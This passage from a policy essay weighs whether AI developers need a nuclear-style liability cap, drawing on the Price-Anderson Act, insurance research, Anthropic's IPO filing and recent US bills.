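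Trout also expects insurers to police AI developers, based on how the nuclear industry works. One pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the liability cover for American reactors. Its engineers inspect the plants and share their findings with the operators. Because the pool has no competitor, it can make demands without losing customers. Operators also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

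*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) adds evidence that nuclear insurers judged the risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, compared with once in 20,000 in the government's best-known study. A 1992 review of the accident record found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

But those figures describe how often a reactor core would be damaged, and insurers never had to price the largest claims from the public because their policies pay only up to a fixed sum. The record is therefore good evidence that insurers can inspect a hazardous plant and price the first layer of losses, but much weaker evidence that they could price an AI catastrophe.

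Trout's account of why the Price-Anderson Act passed is also too simple. He writes that after the government began licensing commercial plants in 1946, utilities largely refused to enter the market without affordable insurance. But private companies could not own reactors until 1954, and several had plants under construction before the Act passed. By the time of this paper, Trout worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, though he states that it did not fund the research.

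### Who could pay $20 billion

In 2024 Trout assumed that AI developers would be judgment-proof to some extent. In his 2025 paper he tested this by asking whether each company could pay about $20 billion, which he took to be the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He did not try to estimate how much damage AI could do.

Based on their finances in mid-2025, he thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Startups such as Imbue, Mistral and Cohere probably could not, because most of their value lies in their staff, software and reputation, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because they might raise new money after a disaster if investors were not scared off.

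Trout thought Elon Musk's xAI was financially safer than the other startups because it had a large supercomputer and the world's richest man behind it. But he estimated that the supercomputer's chips were worth only about $4 billion, and xAI might have been renting them. Musk, as a shareholder, would not normally have to pay the company's debts.

Anthropic's finances have changed a great deal since then. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reviews the prospectus the company published in October 2026 for its first public share sale. At the end of June it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, more than six times Trout's test sum. But it had also signed about $450 billion of cloud computing contracts, most of which it can't cancel. If a disaster bankrupted Anthropic, its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever was left,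 as TEPCO's creditors would have done in Japan.

The results surprised Trout, who had expected the industry's main problem to be that companies could not pay large damages. He now puts more weight on the race for market share, executives' overconfidence and companies' reluctance to pay for safety research that rivals could use. He guesses that neither Musk nor OpenAI's Sam Altman would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash in case of an accident. If he is right, the threat of damages does little to make these companies careful, with or without a cap.

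The results also weaken Trout's 2024 case for a cap, because a cap higher than Alphabet or Microsoft could pay would have to be much more than $200 billion. In 2025 he mentions a limit on liability only briefly, saying it would lower premiums "at the potential cost of moral hazard", the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

He also seems to have changed his mind about whether less AI activity would be bad. In 2024 he gave lower activity as a reason not to raise liability too far. In 2025 he thought competition had probably led AI companies to deploy their products faster and more widely than is good for society, and he counted lower activity among the possible benefits of insurance.

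Trout now recommends an insurance mandate for the few developers at the frontier. Each would carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and the insurer could not exclude cases that insurers usually avoid, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon. Developers could not meet the requirement through a "captive", an insurance company that they own. Trout would encourage them to form a mutual insurer. If they failed to, the government would make insurance companies form a pool.

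According to Trout, the law professor Gabriel Weil would have insurance pay only after the developer had run out of its own assets, whereas under Price-Anderson insurance pays first. Weil's version would do more to keep owners careful, but it would leave them just as exposed to financial ruin.

### What the critics say

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) object in *Catastrophic Liability* that a cap limits what a company pays without limiting the harm an accident does. They credit the nuclear cap with ensuring that victims are paid quickly, but the money comes from the compulsory insurance and the operators' premiums.

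They nevertheless suggest that a cap could persuade AI developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. A federal body would certify a developer's practices, and certified developers would presumably get the cap. They cite the Price-Anderson Act as the model, but reactor companies had to meet safety rules to get a licence, whether or not they wanted the cap. Offering a cap in return for stricter safety might still work for AI, but a developer that already builds without a cap would have little reason to give up much for one.

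Kierans and colleagues also draw on nuclear law to propose that AI developers remain liable when other people misuse their models. A reactor operator can be liable for harm that an intruder causes if the plant's security was inadequate. This matters for the design of a cap because the misuse of a model to make a weapon is one of the catastrophes that worry people most.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, is more concerned about exclusive liability. A nuclear operator is a large company with an expensive plant, but many firms that build products on AI models are small, especially in poorer countries, and could not pay for a disaster. This is a strong objection to making the businesses that deploy AI solely liable. It is weaker against Trout's proposal to place all liability on a few frontier developers, though some of those are startups too.

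Tran also notes that Germany and Austria resisted this part of the Paris Convention, partly because it excuses people who were negligent. Suppose a power company connected an AI agent to its control room against the developer's explicit instructions, and the agent caused a blackout. Under exclusive liability, only the developer would pay. Nuclear law allows this kind of unfairness to keep suppliers in the business and give victims one party to claim against.

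Tran also objects that a government promise to cover AI losses would leave the profits with private companies and pass the losses to taxpayers. Governments have made such promises for vaccines, but Tran doubts that AI is a public good in the same sense, since private companies develop it mostly for profit. The objection applies equally to a cap, except that victims, rather than taxpayers, would bear the losses above it.

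Tran gets parts of the 1957 Act wrong. The Act did not impose strict liability on reactor operators, and it limited the government's guarantee to $500 million. Like Trout, Tran overlooks the private reactors already under construction, and writes that the American industry would almost inevitably have stagnated without some way to share the risk.

### The law in December 2026

No federal statute appears to limit the damages an AI developer can owe. People harmed in an AI accident would have to rely mostly on state tort law, as a reactor's neighbours would have before 1957.

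Some frontier AI laws contain dollar figures that could be mistaken for liability caps. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 defined a "critical harm" as one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion of damage. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, sets its threshold at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. These figures determine which dangers developers have to plan for and do not limit what developers would owe for damage their models cause. California also limits the fine for breaking its rules to $1 million per violation, but the fine goes to the state and does not affect what victims can claim.

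Bills in Congress have mostly dealt with who may sue and for what. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under a federal version of product liability law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would also allow suits over defective designs and failures to warn.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would give AI developers immunity from some lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. It has no cap, so a developer without the immunity would face the same unlimited damages as before.

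### Applying the 1957 test

General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work without protection from liability. AI developers are not holding back now, which suggests they don't need a cap in the same way. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, according to thezvi, and it spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) lists the company's agreements to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029.

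Insurance has not kept up with this spending. OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays a *Financial Times* report. The company was considering setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors to pay claims.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that covering a catastrophic AI incident might be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate," according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* adds that Anthropic called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and said it might suffer large uninsured losses.

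Reactor executives said almost the same thing about their insurers in 1956 to explain why they could not go ahead, whereas Anthropic said it while offering shares to the public. This does not seem to have deterred investors, who reportedly ordered six times as many shares as the company was offering, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

The evidence from AI is stronger than the evidence from reactors begun before the Price-Anderson Act. Those reactors could not hurt anyone for years, while AI developers are already selling products that expose them to claims. Most of Anthropic's cloud contracts also require it to pay whatever happens, whereas General Electric could stop work on its reactors.

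That does not prove that AI developers are willing to bear the cost of a catastrophe, because they may doubt that a court would make them pay it. A reactor accident has an obvious source, but it can be very hard to prove that a particular model caused a cyberattack or a death, or that its developer was at fault. Tran regards these burdens of proof as a basic weakness of existing law. If developers are relying on them, they already have a kind of protection, and a strict liability law without a cap would be a bigger change than it looks.

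Frontier AI companies may also expect a government rescue, as Japanese utilities could, and they expect much larger profits than the reactor companies did. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company with that much to gain will accept a risk that a utility would refuse if it could build a coal plant instead of a reactor.

### Insurers, disasters and small firms

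Defenders of a cap can reply that present investment is a poor guide to the future. One worry is that insurers are withdrawing. Bloomberg Law cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a report that state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. It argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden.

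Other policies also leave gaps. Cyber insurance can cover data breaches, system failures and some fraud involving AI, but it usually excludes injuries and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* (Romanian for "Anthropic's warning"), which cites a CNBC article. Some new AI-specific policies cover a model only if the customer has declared it and uses it for the declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure.

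Insurers' withdrawal from AI coverage mainly affects the businesses that use AI. A hospital or bank whose policy excludes AI might decide not to use it, much as some small valve makers and parts suppliers threatened to leave the nuclear business in 1975. A cap on the developer's liability would not help the hospital much, because patients could still sue the hospital. Making the developer exclusively liable would help, as would an insurance policy that covers AI.

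Insurers may also return to covering AI. They similarly excluded cyberattacks from ordinary policies before a separate cyber insurance market developed, and Semafor notes that they largely adapted to heavy early losses by charging more and covering less. The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, but Trout reports that American cyber insurers still paid out only 32 percent of their premiums in claims that year. The comparison is limited because cyber insurers also protect themselves with low coverage limits and many exclusions for catastrophes.

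Another reply is that a disaster would change investors' minds. Nobody has had to pay for an AI catastrophe, so the present enthusiasm may reflect inexperience. Trout worries about an "AI Three Mile Island" that would damage every company's reputation at once. That fear is reasonable, and investors who ignored 93 pages of warnings might react differently to an actual $50 billion bill. But Congress could respond then, as it did in 1957 and with each renewal. Passing a cap in advance would help companies only until Congress could act, and it would do so by limiting what the first victims could claim.

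A very high cap does nothing for the smallest developers, and compulsory insurance could deter them. Insurers told Trout that they would charge roughly 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and he doubts that they would offer much more than $500 million. An American reactor site pays about 0.2 percent of the limit for its $500 million of cover.

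At those rates, $2 billion of AI cover would cost between $120 million and $200 million a year. Anthropic could pay that out of a few days' revenue. Mistral's annualised revenue was about $30 million when Trout was writing. He suggests that a law that applied to smaller developers could require less cover from companies that do less.

Nuclear history suggests that liability is most likely to deter suppliers. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft are richer than most of the developers they supply, so people harmed by an insolvent startup would have good reason to sue them, as an American reactor's neighbours might have sued Westinghouse after an accident. So far this risk has not stopped Amazon, Microsoft and Google from signing very large contracts with Anthropic under existing law. Their contracts may protect them from some claims, but a developer's promise to cover a supplier's losses is worth little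 if the developer is bankrupt.

### Four ways to read the nuclear record

People who believe the nuclear industry would not have existed without the 1957 liability cap will see a cap as necessary for a dangerous new technology. By that reasoning, Congress should offer AI developers a cap if they refuse to build without one. They have not refused, so the argument does not yet apply to them, even if it is right about reactors. It would apply to a developer or supplier that left the market over liability, as General Electric appears to have done in India.

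Another reading of the nuclear history is that suppliers needed protection but operators did not need a cap. Japan built its industry with unlimited liability for operators and protection for suppliers. The AI equivalent would give the developer sole, unlimited liability and protect chipmakers, cloud companies and perhaps the businesses that deploy the models. Victims would know whom to sue and could claim everything the developer had. But they could not sue the richer companies around it, so the rule makes sense only with a large insurance requirement. There is also little reason to excuse suppliers until they show signs of leaving.

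In 1956 the AEC's staff wanted the government to promise full compensation. Trout supports a similar idea for losses too large for private insurers, with the government charging developers a premium that reflects the risk. The fee for the original federal nuclear indemnity was tiny. At the rate Japan charged its reactor operators before Fukushima, 0.03 percent, an indemnity of $200 billion would cost a developer $60 million a year. At the later rate of 0.2 percent, it would cost $400 million. If there were a one-in-100 chance each year of paying the full amount, the government would need $2 billion a year to break even.

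Nobody knows which of these figures is closest, and the government would be under pressure to choose a low one. Trout suggests that prediction markets could one day help set the price, but says they would need a lot of work first. He also warns that a badly designed government guarantee would encourage recklessness. Still, even if the premium were too low, developers would pay something for a risk they now pay nothing for, and victims would have a right to compensation.

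The last interpretation is that reactor companies exaggerated their need for a cap and would have built anyway, in which case AI needs no special rule. Ordinary law doesn't cap damages, and it leaves investors with the risk they have evidently chosen to take. Victims could still struggle to prove their claims or collect from a bankrupt company, but Congress could fix much of that by requiring insurance and imposing strict liability without capping damages. It has never tried this combination with reactors, so nuclear history can't show whether companies would accept it.
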